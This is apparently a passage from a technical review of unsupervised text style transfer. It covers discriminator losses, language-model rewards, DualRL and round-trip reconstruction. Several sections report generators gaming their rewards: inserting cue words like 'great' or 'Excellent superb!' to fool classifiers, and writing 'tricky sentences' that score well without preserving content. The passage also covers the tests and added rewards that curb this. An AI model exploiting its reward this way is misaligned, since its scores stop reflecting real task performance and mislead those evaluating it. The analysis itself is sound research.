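Under a language model of the target style, the source sentences are much more predictable than the rewrites, even though they have the wrong style. In one Amazon example, "This item does not provide full coverage as the picture suggests" became "This item does am scratch full retains as the manual magnets". On Yelp, Style Transformer appended "Excellent superb!" to three of the four negative reviews that Cho and colleagues print, so training a discriminator alongside it did not stop it from inserting cue words either.

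### The discriminator as a ratio of energies

An energy is a number that a model assigns to an input, low when the input is typical of what the model has learned and high when it is not. Cho and colleagues treat the discriminator's two raw scores as negative energies, one for each style:

$$D(y,\text{tgt}) = \frac{e^{-E(y,\text{tgt})}}{e^{-E(y,\text{tgt})} + e^{-E(y,\text{src})}}$$

The style loss is then $E(y,\text{tgt}) + \log\left(e^{-E(y,\text{tgt})} + e^{-E(y,\text{src})}\right)$. Differentiating the logarithm gives $-D\,\nabla E(y,\text{tgt}) - (1-D)\,\nabla E(y,\text{src})$, and adding the gradient of the other term leaves

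$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{style} = (1-D)\left(\nabla E(y,\text{tgt}) - \nabla E(y,\text{src})\right)$$

The generator moves against this gradient, so each step lowers the output's energy under the target style and raises its energy under the source style, with equal weight on both. The factor $1-D$ shrinks as the generator fools the discriminator, but the discriminator's updates keep raising it again.

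Cho and colleagues then equate energy with perplexity, so $E(y,\text{src})$ roughly measures how improbable $y$ is under a language model of the source style. Formal and informal answers on the same forum share their topics, most of their vocabulary and nearly all of their grammar. A sentence that moves far away from informal answers is therefore likely to move away from formal ones too.

An example with invented numbers shows how the generator could gain from this. Suppose each energy is the negative log probability of the sentence under an ideal language model of one style, and the task is to rewrite a complaint about soup in a positive style.

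| Output | Energy, positive | Energy, negative | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| the soup was cold | 13 | 10 | 0.05 |
| the soup was great | 10 | 14 | 0.98 |
| superb soup great was great | 30 | 38 | 0.9997 |

The last string is far less likely than "the soup was great" in a positive review, and its energy there is 20 points higher. But its energy in a negative review is 24 points higher, so the discriminator gives it a higher score. An increase in energy under the source style offsets an equal increase under the target style.

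### Where the argument is weak

The discriminator does not uniquely determine the two energies. Adding any function $g(y)$ to both multiplies the numerator and denominator of the ratio by $e^{-g(y)}$, which cancels, and $\nabla g$ cancels in the generator's gradient. If $g(y) = -E(y,\text{src})$, the source-style energy becomes zero for every sentence. The description then no longer includes a push away from the source style, but training does not change.

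Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) used this freedom in image classifiers in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. They defined an image's probability from the classifier's raw scores, so shifting all the scores for one image changes its probability but not its classification. They had to train for these probabilities, as well as on labels, to make them meaningful. Style Transformer's discriminator has no such training, so the ratio doesn't imply that its energies can be read as perplexities.

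Even if the energies were perplexities, it would be too strong to conclude that the style loss opposes fluency. Suppose each energy is the sum of a part common to both styles, which measures how much a sentence resembles ordinary English, and a part specific to one style. Lowering the target-style energy then pulls the sentence towards ordinary English exactly as hard as raising the source-style energy pushes it away. The common part cancels out of the gradient, so the style loss neither rewards nor penalises fluency. This is still bad for fluency because, as the Bayes ratio shows for any classifier reward, nothing in the style loss keeps the sentence fluent.

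Cho and colleagues' "source-style" energy is the energy the discriminator assigns to the answer "false", and the false examples it trains on include the generator's own transferred sentences. A perfect discriminator trained this way would reject word salad, because real sentences never look like that. The actual discriminator evidently did not reject enough of it. It may have lagged behind the generator, or the reconstructions among its true examples may have contained the same faults.

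Cho and colleagues plot perplexity during training on GYAFC's Family & Relationships data to support their account. For Style Transformer, perplexity rises sharply at first and then falls. They attribute the rise to the push away from the source style and the fall to the pull towards the target style. But both have the weight $1-D$ at every step, so the formula doesn't explain why one would act before the other.

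The curve also plots only perplexity under a language model of the target style. It shows that the outputs drift away from target-style text early in training and later return part of the way. The explanation requires that they also drift away from source-style text, which the curve does not show, and a generator halfway through learning to rewrite could produce the same bump. Also plotting perplexity under a source-style model would be a more direct test. Cho and colleagues' own model has a smaller bump, but it differs from Style Transformer in several ways.

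### Language models as the remedy

If sentences become less fluent because the style loss does not constrain fluency, an obvious remedy is to add a language model. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer using Language Models as Discriminators* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) had already gone further and replaced the binary discriminator with a language model trained on real sentences of the target style. The generator's loss is the negative log probability of its output under that model. This gives the generator a score for every word, so it can learn which word made a sentence unlikely.

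This loss also avoids the problem with the energies. A language model's probabilities must sum to one over all sentences, so the model cannot give every sentence a higher probability, and adding an arbitrary $g(y)$ is no longer harmless. The loss has no source-style term either, so the generator cannot exploit one by writing something improbable.

Yang and colleagues first tried training the language model to give the generator's outputs a low probability, as a discriminator would. On the word-cipher task, this improved BLEU by at most 0.9 points, and lowered it by 5.1 when all the words were enciphered. Training also diverged easily. They therefore trained the language model on real sentences only and froze it. On Yelp, they compared this approach with the earlier systems and with a combination of the language model and Hu and colleagues' sentiment classifier.

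| System | Accuracy | Self-BLEU | Perplexity, made negative | Perplexity, made positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real sentences of that sentiment | – | – | 35.8 | 38.8 |
| Shen and colleagues | 79.5% | 12.4 | 50.4 | 52.7 |
| Hu and colleagues (classifier) | 87.7% | 65.6 | 115.6 | 239.8 |
| Language model | 83.3% | 38.6 | 30.3 | 42.1 |
| Language model and classifier | 91.2% | 57.8 | 47.0 | 60.9 |

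Adding the language model to the classifier cuts perplexity by more than half and raises accuracy, but modestly lowers self-BLEU. Trained with the classifier alone, the generator turned "maintenance is equally incompetent" into "maintenance is equally hilarious". Trained with both, it produced "maintenance is equally great". However, Yang and colleagues used only automatic measures, and their language model trains the generator to lower something close to perplexity.

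Cho and colleagues keep the discriminator and add a language model beside it. Their fluency loss compares the generator's word probabilities at each position with those of a frozen language model of the target style:

$$\mathcal{L}_{fluency} = -\sum_i p_G^{\,i}(y) \cdot \log p_{LM}^{\,i}(y)$$

where each $p^{\,i}$ lists the probabilities of all possible words at position $i$. Its weight is 0.05, against 1.0 for the style loss. They also build the generator, the discriminator and the language model from BART, a network pretrained to repair corrupted text. Using one network for all three gives them the same vocabulary, so the gradient can pass between them. Results on Family & Relationships separate some of these changes:

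| Model | Accuracy | Similarity to human rewrite | Accepted as grammatical | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 95.4% | 76.4 | 79.8% | 34 |
| No fluency loss | 90.8% | 82.4 | 75.4% | 41 |
| Discriminator not pretrained | 90.8% | 74.7 | 65.1% | 44 |
| Neither | 92.0% | 74.6 | 51.7% | 54 |
| Style Transformer | 60.6% | 71.7 | 45.4% | 167 |

The two measures of fluency differ on which changes helped most. Measured by perplexity, most of the improvement comes before the fluency loss or the pretrained discriminator is added. The model with neither already scores 54, close to the source text's 52, although it trains against the same style loss as Style Transformer. This counts against the idea that fooling a discriminator inevitably ruins fluency, and it suggests that much of Style Transformer's trouble came from starting with a generator that had learned little English. Measured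 by grammatical acceptability, however, the same model is barely better than Style Transformer, and most of the gain comes from the fluency loss and the pretrained discriminator.

A pretrained discriminator improves fluency even without the fluency loss, which would be unexpected if only the form of the loss mattered. When the discriminator is pretrained, adding the fluency loss lowers similarity to the human rewrites from 82.4 to 76.4.

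Cho and colleagues asked human raters to pick the best of four systems' outputs for 20 source sentences from each of two datasets. The systems were their own model, Style Transformer, StyIns (another adversarial method) and Masker (which replaces words using a pretrained language model). On Entertainment & Music, raters chose Cho and colleagues' model 62.1% of the time for fluency and 71.5% for style, compared with 4.6% and 3.9% for Style Transformer. For content, they chose Masker slightly more often than Cho and colleagues' model (44.6% to 40.0%).

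On Amazon, Masker and the new model were practically tied on fluency and style, and Masker won on content by 40.9% to 20.7%. Masker leaves many sentences almost unchanged, which helps it on content and fluency, but its transfer accuracy there was only 27.7%. With so few sentences, only the large gaps mean much, such as the one in fluency, where Style Transformer won just 4.4% of the choices on Amazon.

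### What a language model does not catch

A language model's score, like a classifier's, depends only on the output. A generator can exploit this score by writing shorter sentences. A sentence's log probability is the sum of its words' log probabilities, so each extra word lowers it, and the shortest sentences tend to score best. Yang and colleagues saw their generator drift towards very short outputs, so they divided the loss by length and forced each output to be as long as its source.

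Those fixes leave a bias toward common words. Yang and colleagues' language-model system has a perplexity of 30.3 on sentences it made negative, lower than the 35.8 of real negative reviews. It turned "the food is fresh and the environment is good" into "the food is bad, the food is bad", and it turned praise for a wine selection into a complaint about a food selection. They call this over-smoothing.

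He, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Probabilistic Formulation of Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, trace part of the problem to a missing term. Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the generator's distribution over outputs for a source $x$. Its divergence from the language model is

$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{LM}) = -H(q) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p_{LM}(y)\right]$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of $q$, a measure of how varied its outputs are. Yang and colleagues' loss has only the last term, which is lowest when the generator always writes the language model's single most probable sentence. Including the entropy rewards variety.

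The divergence term does not reward the generator for using the source. It could bring the divergence to zero by outputting a random sample from the language model for every complaint. To prevent this, He and colleagues rely on a separate term for reconstructing the source from the output.

Li and colleagues' retrieval baseline comes close to such a generator. Its outputs are fluent because it returns an existing sentence of the target sentiment, chosen for its similarity to the source. Yang and colleagues scored nine systems against human rewrites. The retrieval baseline had the highest accuracy, 95.1%, and the lowest perplexity in both transfer directions, but its BLEU against those rewrites was 1.3.

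*Structured Content Preservation for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2018) partly addresses this by conditioning the language model on the source. Before scoring the output, the model receives the style label and the average of the source's noun vectors. A fluent sentence about wine should score worse when the source was about soup. But the average doesn't record who did what, so "the waiter ignored the manager" and "the manager ignored the waiter" produce the same average.

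## Dual reinforcement learning: rewarding a sentence that can be translated back

A reward for round-trip reconstruction depends on the source sentence as well as the output, unlike the scores from a style classifier or a language model. If one model rewrites a complaint as praise and a second model, which turns praise into complaints, can recover the original, the praise probably kept the content.

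Pang and Gimpel use this test as a loss, as do Dai and colleagues in Style Transformer. Other researchers use it as a reward alongside the classifier's reward. This prevents some ways of exploiting the classifier but not others.

### Deleting the sentiment and writing it back

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Unpaired Sentiment-to-Sentiment Translation*, took a step towards this design, although their two networks don't work in opposite directions. The neutraliser classifies each word of the source as one to keep or delete. The emotionaliser takes the remaining words and a sentiment, and generates a full sentence with that sentiment.

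In each training step, the neutraliser deletes words from a real sentence, and the emotionaliser learns by ordinary likelihood to restore the original from what is left. The emotionaliser also writes one sentence with the original sentiment and one with the opposite sentiment. Each of the two earns a reward that combines BLEU, for content, with the confidence $C$ of a frozen classifier in the requested sentiment:

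$$R = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{\text{BLEU}\cdot C}{\beta^2\,\text{BLEU} + C}, \qquad \beta = 0.5$$

The sum of the two rewards trains only the neutraliser, by policy gradient. The network that chooses the words never receives the classifier's score, so the system can exploit the classifier only through what it deletes.

Both networks need pretraining. Xu and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier that gives each word an attention weight, and trained the neutraliser to delete words with above-average weights. They tested what each component contributes on Yelp, measuring accuracy with a separate classifier and content preservation with BLEU against the source.

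| Version | Accuracy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Emotionaliser alone, given the whole source | 41.8% | 25.7 |
| Both networks, warm start only | 70.6% | 17.0 |
| Both networks, rewards only | 85.7% | 1.1 |
| Both networks, warm start and rewards | 80.0% | 22.5 |
| Cross-aligned autoencoder | 93.2% | 1.2 |

The version trained only with rewards did badly on its own reward, even though its high accuracy and almost total loss of content resemble exploitation. Putting its accuracy and BLEU into the reward formula gives about 0.013, against 0.26 for the full system. Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of getting two randomly initialised networks to teach each other, and the low value supports this explanation. Keeping the content would have raised the reward, but the networks never learned to do it.

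The full system scores 13 points lower on accuracy than the cross-aligned autoencoder but keeps far more of the source. Human annotators, who scored 200 items from 1 to 10, found the same pattern with a smaller gap. They gave the full system 5.08 for meaning against 3.87, and 6.99 for sentiment against 7.67. Its errors are still easy to find. For example, it changed "Worst cleaning job ever!" to "Excellent outstanding job ever!", which drops the mention of cleaning.

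### Two models, one for each direction

Deleting words works only if particular words carry the style. Luo, Li and colleagues, in *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, give the counterexample "The only thing I was offered was a free dessert!!!", a complaint with no negative word to delete. Their system, DualRL, uses a model $f$ to rewrite sentences from style $X$ to style $Y$ and a model $g$ to rewrite them from $Y$ to $X$, with no deletion step.

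Suppose $f$ turns the source $x$ into $y'$. The output earns two rewards:

$$R_s = P(s_Y \mid y') \qquad\qquad R_c = P_g(x \mid y')$$

$R_s$ is a frozen classifier's probability for the target style. $R_c$ is the probability that $g$, given $y'$, writes exactly the source sentence. Luo and colleagues also tried letting $g$ write a sentence and measuring its BLEU against the source, but this did poorly in preliminary experiments. They combine the two rewards as

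$$R = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{R_c\,R_s}{\beta^2 R_c + R_s}, \qquad \beta = 0.5$$

This is the same weighted harmonic mean that Xu and colleagues use, and dividing through by $R_c R_s$ makes the weights visible:

$$\frac{1}{R} = \frac{0.8}{R_c} + \frac{0.2}{R_s}$$

Content therefore carries four times the weight of style. In a harmonic mean, a high score on one side can't make up for a very low score on the other, so an output that drops the content earns little reward. An output with a style score of 1.0 and a content score of 0.05 has a plain average of 0.525, but an equally weighted harmonic mean gives it 0.095, and DualRL's version gives it 0.062.

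An output that scores 0.95 on style and 0.90 on content gets 0.92 from the equally weighted mean and 0.91 from DualRL's mean. An excellent rewrite should score this high, but a one-word insertion may too. The table below shows why, using the style probabilities from the invented soup example at the start and adding invented chances that $g$ recovers "the soup was cold".

| Output of $f$ | Style | Chance of recovering the source | Plain average | DualRL's reward |
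|---|---|---|---|---|
| the parking was great | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| the soup was great | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| the soup was cold | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| the soup was hot | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| great the soup was cold | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The reward deals well with the change of subject in the first row, which the classifier alone would have scored 0.98. But it gives very little to "the soup was great", a good rewrite, because the soup could have been cold, bland, salty or late, and $g$ has to guess which. "Great the soup was cold" loses no information, so $g$ only has to delete a word. A legitimate change of sentiment usually loses some information about the source, and the round trip penalises that loss.

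The fourth row shows a benefit of this pressure. *A Hierarchical Reinforced Sequence Operation Method for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2019) uses it in a system that edits a sentence one word at a time by inserting, replacing or deleting. The method rewards replacements from which a reverse operation can recover the original word, to encourage changing "delicious" to "bland" rather than "bad", which could equally have come from "caring". It doesn't give this reward to insertions because deleting the inserted word always restores the source, so the reward would do no good.

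Taken as written, the formula also gives style little influence until $g$ is already good at recovering the source, and less influence for long sentences than for short ones. $R_c$ is the probability of a whole sentence, so it is a product with one factor per word. Ten words with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, and ten with 0.5 each give 0.001. When $R_c$ is 0.001, raising the style score from 0.01 to 1 raises the reward by only about 2.5%.

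### How DualRL trains

Neither model can learn much from rewards at the start, when $g$ recovers nothing. So Luo and colleagues first train both models for five epochs on artificial pairs. They build these pairs with a simple system from Li and colleagues that swaps phrases of one style for phrases of the other.

Dual training then alternates between updating $f$ and $g$. To update $f$, it samples a real sentence $x$, generates rewrites, scores each one with the classifier and with $g$, and raises the probability of each rewrite in proportion to its reward. It then updates $g$ in the same way, using $f$ to score content.

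With rewards alone, the sentences deteriorate, so Luo and colleagues mix in supervised steps. They take a human-written sentence $y$ in the target style, have $g$ rewrite it as $x'$, and train $f$ to produce $y$ from $x'$. These steps come after every iteration at first, then less often, until after roughly 48,000 iterations there is one for every hundred reward updates.

The supervised steps also affect the content reward, because they train $g$ to recover real source sentences from $f$'s own outputs. This makes $g$ better at undoing the changes $f$ often makes. If $f$ began to put "great" at the front of sentences, $g$ would learn to remove it, and the insertion would lower the content reward even less.

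### Results and the ablation

Luo and colleagues measured accuracy with a separately trained classifier and computed BLEU against four human rewrites. Three annotators also rated outputs for style, content and fluency from 1 to 5, and a rewrite counted as successful if it scored at least 4 on all three.

| System | Yelp accuracy | Yelp BLEU | Yelp success | GYAFC accuracy | GYAFC BLEU | GYAFC success |
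|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-aligned autoencoder | 75.3% | 17.9 | 14% | 70.5% | 3.6 | 3% |
| Xu and colleagues | 64.9% | 37.0 | 17% | 79.5% | 2.0 | 2% |
| Phrase swapping (source of the artificial pairs) | 81.8% | 45.5 | 23% | 52.9% | 35.2 | 9% |
| Unsupervised machine translation | 95.4% | 44.5 | 40% | 70.8% | 33.4 | 21% |
| DualRL | 85.6% | 55.2 | 54% | 71.1% | 41.9 | 28% |

DualRL clearly improves on the phrase-swapping system that supplied its first training pairs. On Yelp, its classifier accuracy is lower than that of the translation system Zhang and colleagues adapted to style transfer, but annotators judged more of DualRL's rewrites successful. The annotators' judgments are more trustworthy here, because the classifier put only 74.0% of the human rewrites in the target style. On GYAFC, where the task is to change formality, Xu and colleagues' word-deletion method fails almost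 completely.

More than half of DualRL's Yelp rewrites satisfied the annotators, so its generator did not collapse into exploiting its rewards. How much of that is due to the rewards? The ablation removes either the reward updates or the supervised steps during dual training. These are the annotators' ratings on Yelp:

| Dual training | Style | Content | Fluency | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and supervised steps | 4.11 | 4.33 | 4.31 | 54% |
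| Rewards only | 4.29 | 4.08 | 3.73 | 43% |
| Supervised steps only | 3.45 | 4.19 | 4.31 | 41% |

With rewards only, the generator scored best on style and worst on content and fluency. Luo and colleagues attribute this to "tricky sentences" that earn a high reward without being good. In their example, the generator turned "We sit down and got some really slow and lazy service" into "We sit down and got some really great and great service", which they say gets a high reward for content as well as style. Nine of the output's eleven words come straight from the source, so $g$ only has to recover "slow" and "lazy", both common complaints about service.

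Regular supervised training on real sentences largely prevented this, while the round-trip reward did not. A supervised step on a real target-style sentence raises the probability of text that people write, which doesn't include phrases like "great and great service".

The ablation either includes both the classifier reward and the reconstruction reward for content or leaves out both, so it does not isolate the effect of the content reward. Adding both rewards to the supervised steps raised the style rating by 0.66 points and the content rating by 0.14. The supervised steps, which are also a method in their own right, thus preserve most of the content in DualRL's outputs without any reward for it.

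### Two other meanings of back-translation

The supervised steps are back-translation as in machine translation, with a model's output as the artificial input and a real sentence as the correct answer. Subramanian and colleagues use back-translation as their main training signal, with no classifier reward. A single model rewrites a sentence $x$ in a randomly chosen style as $\tilde{x}$, then learns to produce $x$ from $\tilde{x}$ and the original style label. They also use a denoising loss, which trains the model to restore sentences in which some words have been dropped and shuffled.

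DualRL's content reward trains the model that writes the rewrite, so it encourages rewrites that are easy to translate back. Back-translation trains only the step that recovers the source from $\tilde{x}$. Because the gradient does not pass through the writing of $\tilde{x}$, back-translation does not reward leaving clues there that make the source easier to recover.

Such a system could also recover every source by copying its input, as Style Transformer did without its style loss. *Transductive Learning for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2021) adds a style loss for this reason.

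Subramanian and colleagues rely on the early part of training to avoid this. At that stage $\tilde{x}$ has lost most of the source's content, so the style label is the decoder's most useful information, and the decoder learns to follow it. But on full-length Yelp reviews, a model whose decoder had access to every input word soon drifted towards copying, with high self-BLEU and poor accuracy. They therefore merged the encoder's vectors for each run of neighbouring words into one, which makes word-by-word copying harder.

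Removing back-translation from the system lowered accuracy on the standard Yelp test from 80% to 69% and reference BLEU from 25.8 to 16.4, so back-translation improved both style and content here. *Generic resources are what you need* (2021) combines the two approaches. Two pretrained models, one per direction, make training pairs for each other, while a frozen classifier rewards style and a direct comparison with the source rewards content.

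Prabhumoye, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2018) use the term "back-translation" differently in *Style Transfer Through Back-Translation*. They translate the English source into French and feed the French sentence to the encoder of a French-to-English translation system. The encoder's vectors then go to one of two decoders, one per style, which writes the new English sentence guided by a classifier's loss. They hope that translation keeps the meaning and weakens the style, since earlier work had found that it weakens traces of an author's gender.

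This is a sensible plan for gender, but not for sentiment. A competent translator renders "delicious" as "délicieux", because the sentiment is part of the meaning. Eleven people compared the system's outputs with those of the cross-aligned autoencoder:

| Task | Accuracy, French route | Accuracy, autoencoder | Meaning better, French route | Meaning better, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's gender | 57.0% | 60.4% | 43.4% | 15.2% |
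| Political slant | 88.0% | 75.8% | 39.6% | 14.6% |
| Sentiment | 87.2% | 80.4% | 23.2% | 35.9% |

For gender, translating through French preserved meaning better but was slightly less accurate. For sentiment, Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that their system transferred style better but preserved meaning less well. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern on Yelp, where the system reached 95.4% accuracy but a reference BLEU of 5.0, compared with 17.9 for the cross-aligned autoencoder.

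No step in the French route checks that the source can be recovered from the final output. The survey *Text Style Transfer* (2020) therefore suggests adding a cycle loss, and questions whether the translated representation is free of style. A follow-up, *Style Transfer Through Multilingual and Feedback-Based Back-Translation* (2018), translates through several languages and adds feedback that pushes the output towards the original sentence. It reports gains mainly in accuracy, with meaning still preserved.

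### How closely does reconstruction track content?

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the round trip tolerates changes of wording better than word overlap does, but object that its correlation with content preservation "can be weak". The correlation can weaken because the second model can predict what the first one dropped, or because it can use cues that the first one should have removed.

A generator can easily restore deleted words when they are predictable. Lorandi, Mohamed and McGuinness, in *Adapting the CycleGAN Architecture for Text Style Transfer*, trained two generators with a cycle loss and a discriminator for each sentiment. One generator was supposed to make "awesome breakfast !" negative and wrote "breakfast !". The other can restore the source fairly often by adding a stock word of praise. The system kept more of the source's wording than the three earlier systems compared,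 with a self-BLEU of up to 32.4 against 11.2 for the best of them. Its accuracy at that setting was 68%, and Lorandi and colleagues attribute part of the high overlap to unchanged sentiment words.

An insertion provides a leftover cue, and *Learning from Bootstrapping and Stepwise Reinforcement Reward* (Liu and Chen, 2022) comes closest to testing this. Liu and Chen trained BART on 30,000 artificial pairs, matched by word overlap, and then on a frozen classifier's reward plus a round-trip reward, the BLEU between the source and the back-translated output. When every word of an output received the same reward, the generator "appended a limited set of phrases" to the source sentences. The round-trip reward did not discourage this, since removing a stock phrase restores the source.

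| Training on Yelp (30,000 sentences) | Accuracy | Reference BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial pairs only | 81.3% | 26.5 |
| Same reward for every word | 85.1% | 26.5 |
| Reward weighted by word | 81.1% | 50.4 |

Giving every word the same reward raised accuracy by about four points but did not improve BLEU. Liu and Chen then weighted each word's share of the reward by the classifier's attention to that word, which nearly doubled BLEU but lost those four points. Because they changed how the reward was distributed among the words and kept its components, the round trip alone can't explain the failure. The failure does show that a generator can satisfy a round-trip reward while adding stock phrases.

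*Fighting Offensive Language on Social Media with Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2018) includes a classifier check on the returned sentence in its loss. This check would not help much with insertions either, because the sentence regains its original style once the second model deletes the stock phrase.

The best evidence for the round trip is Pang and Gimpel's comparison of losses, in which the cycle loss improved content preservation more than any other single addition to the cross-aligned autoencoder. But their loss works like back-translation. The first transfer outputs discrete words, which block the gradient, so the loss trains only the second transfer. The result therefore supports training a model to recover real sentences from its own rewrites, but it is weaker evidence for rewarding a generator when its rewrites are easy to recover. Subramanian and colleagues' ablation has the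 same limit.

Luo and colleagues report that BLEU against human rewrites correlates with the annotators' content ratings across systems, at 0.96 on Yelp, but they give no such figure for $R_c$. Comparing $R_c$ with human ratings for each output would have tested the reward more directly, by showing how often a sentence that can be translated back also preserves the content of the original.

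## Yelp reviews: adding "great" to the front of a sentence

A round-trip reward does little to penalize an inserted word because the second model can delete it. Liu and colleagues checked content more directly by rewarding each output for resembling its source. On Yelp, an early version of their generator still learned to put "great" in front of sentences it was supposed to rewrite. They measured how much of the accuracy depended on this trick and largely removed it by adding rewards for fluency and naturalness.

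### The generator and its rewards

The generator is GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. Its input is the source sentence followed by a marker for the target style, and its output is the rewrite.

Training has two stages. The first resembles Style Transformer's training, with a cycle loss, a self-reconstruction loss and a classifier reward. Liu and colleagues keep the checkpoint with the highest average of accuracy and BLEU on development data, and the second stage starts from there, replacing the cycle loss with rewards for content, fluency and naturalness. For a source $x$, an output $y$ and a target style $s$, the four rewards are

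$$r_{cls}=\log f_{cls}(y,s) \qquad r_{sim}=LP(x,y)^{0.25}\;\text{SIM}(x,y)$$

$$r_{lang}=\text{ppl}(x)-\text{ppl}(y) \qquad r_{adv}=\log f_{adv}(y)$$

On Yelp, the generator minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left(2\,r_{cls}+20\,r_{sim}+2\,r_{lang}+0.5\,r_{adv}\right)+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{rec}$$

averaged over sentences, where $\mathcal{L}_{rec}$ is the self-reconstruction loss. The first term is the usual classifier reward. The fluency reward $r_{lang}$ is positive when a language model, trained further on the reviews, finds the output more predictable than the source. The naturalness reward $r_{adv}$ comes from a discriminator that keeps learning to tell real sentences from the generator's outputs, whatever their style.

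SIM measures the similarity between the embeddings of the source and the output, each computed by averaging the vectors of the text's word fragments. Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) developed it in *Beyond BLEU* as a reward for machine translation, because BLEU gives no credit for synonyms. They trained the vectors on 16.77 million paraphrase pairs so that a sentence would be closer to its paraphrase than to the most similar unrelated sentence.

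Translation systems that they trained on SIM alone tended to write long sentences with repeated words. A penalty on long outputs only made the systems favour short ones, so Wieting and colleagues penalised any difference in length:

$$LP(x,y)=\exp\left(1-\frac{\max(|x|,|y|)}{\min(|x|,|y|)}\right)$$

This is 1 when the lengths match and smaller otherwise. Liu and colleagues print the fraction upside down, which would reward a mismatch, but this is probably a misprint, since they say they use the whole measure from the translation work.

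### The exploit and the deletion test

When Liu and colleagues trained the second stage without the fluency reward and the discriminator, the generator put a strongly positive or negative word first and left the rest of the sentence nearly unchanged. To see how much accuracy depended on that word, they deleted the first word of every output and measured again.

| Model | Accuracy | Perplexity | Reference BLEU | Accuracy without the first word |
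|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 91.7% | 392 | 18.7 | not given |
| Second stage, no fluency reward or discriminator | 95.2% | 353 | 20.7 | 58.4% |
| Second stage, all rewards | 94.2% | 292 | 20.7 | 88.2% |

The exploiting model scores better than the model it started from on all three usual measures. Its accuracy and reference BLEU are also higher than those of all five earlier systems in the comparison, whose best scores are 89.0% and 19.8, and its perplexity is in the middle of their range. In a results table, these numbers would have looked like progress. The exploiting model even matches the final model's reference BLEU, because the exploit, like the human rewrites, keeps much of the source's wording.

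The generator's reward came from a convolutional network, but the accuracy figures come from fastText, so the exploit carried over to a different kind of classifier. This isn't surprising because both classifiers learned from the same reviews, in which "great" is strong evidence of a positive label. FastText also averages the vectors of a sentence's words, so a word like "great" counts wherever it appears, much as in the invented classifier that scored "great the soup was cold".

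The deletion test shows that the exploit was common but not universal. The classifier assigns only 4.1% of unchanged source sentences to the target style. If every output had been its source with one word added in front, accuracy after deleting the first word would have been about that low. It was 58.4%, so more than half of the outputs contained some other change that the classifier recognised. For at least 37% of the outputs, though, the label depended on the first word.

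The final model's drop of 6 points is harder to interpret because some good rewrites begin with a sentiment word, as in "great food", and deleting it removes real evidence of the style. Liu and colleagues do not report running the same test on human-written reviews, which would have shown how large a drop is normal. The test also detects only this trick, so it would miss the "Excellent superb!" that Style Transformer adds to the end of reviews and the nouns that Liu and colleagues' own generator learned to swap on Amazon. Their code page, *Direct Style Transfer*, includes the models' outputs next to the source sentences, so other researchers can try further tests.

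Adding a cue word is an example of what the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls feature-level exploitation, which means amplifying surface traits that go with high scores without doing the task. The survey considers it the most common form of reward hacking. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) deliberately optimised a similar reward, training a paraphraser to cause errors in sentiment classifiers. They had to forbid it from adding words such as "nonetheless".

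### Why BLEU favours the first word

Liu and colleagues also trained a version using BLEU against the source, instead of SIM, as the content reward. It inserted cue words more often, and one of their examples shows why. For the source "just a frozen patty cooked like a home one .", the version trained with BLEU wrote "great a frozen patty cooked like a home one .", which leaves nine of the source's ten tokens in an unbroken run. The final model wrote "just a great patty cooked like a home one ."

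Both outputs change exactly one word. In the first, the changed word is at the edge of the sentence, so it breaks one word pair, one three-word sequence and one four-word sequence:

$$\left(\tfrac{9}{10}\cdot\tfrac{8}{9}\cdot\tfrac{7}{8}\cdot\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^{1/4}=0.880$$

In the second, the changed word is in third place and belongs to two pairs, three three-word sequences and three four-word sequences:

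$$\left(\tfrac{9}{10}\cdot\tfrac{7}{9}\cdot\tfrac{5}{8}\cdot\tfrac{4}{7}\right)^{1/4}=0.707$$

The gap of 0.173 comes entirely from the position of the change. Position also matters when the generator adds a word instead of replacing one. Adding a word before a 12-token sentence leaves all the original sequences intact and gives a self-BLEU of 0.91, while adding it in the middle breaks some of them and gives 0.76.

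BLEU penalises an insertion at the end as little as one at the beginning, so it does not explain why this generator puts the word at the front. Possibly this is because GPT-2 writes its first word immediately after the style marker. It could then learn a simple rule of turning the marker into one sentiment word and copying the source after it.

The clearest case among the printed examples is a complaint that Wendy's has been "cheap with their drink refills". The version trained with BLEU put "great" in front and left the complaint in place, for a self-BLEU of 93.0. The final model wrote "wendy 's has been great with their drink refills for years .", which reverses the complaint and keeps its subject. Its self-BLEU is only 57.2, because it replaces four words with one and BLEU also penalises the shorter output.

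### Why embedding similarity favours it too

SIM gives partial credit for related words, so it is more tolerant of a proper edit, but it still scores the exploit higher. The patty sentence with "great" at the front scores 94.6 out of 100, against 88.5 for the proper edit. For the refills sentence, the scores are 97.5 and 84.9.

An average of word vectors is the same in any order, so position doesn't matter here, only how far the average moves. Adding a word with vector $g$ to a sentence of $n$ words with average $m$ moves the average by $(g-m)/(n+1)$. Replacing a word $w$ with $g$ moves it by $(g-w)/n$, which is usually further if $w$ carried a distinct meaning. In the patty sentence, the exploit removes only "just", while the proper edit removes "frozen".

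SIM's penalty is reasonable here, because the proper edit drops a fact about the meal, whether the patty was frozen. The source has no opinion word to replace, so making it positive requires omitting something, contradicting something or adding praise. Another printed example, "this was my first stop in looking for a wedding dress", expresses no opinion, and its label presumably comes from the review it appeared in. The final model changed "first" to "best", which also changes a fact.

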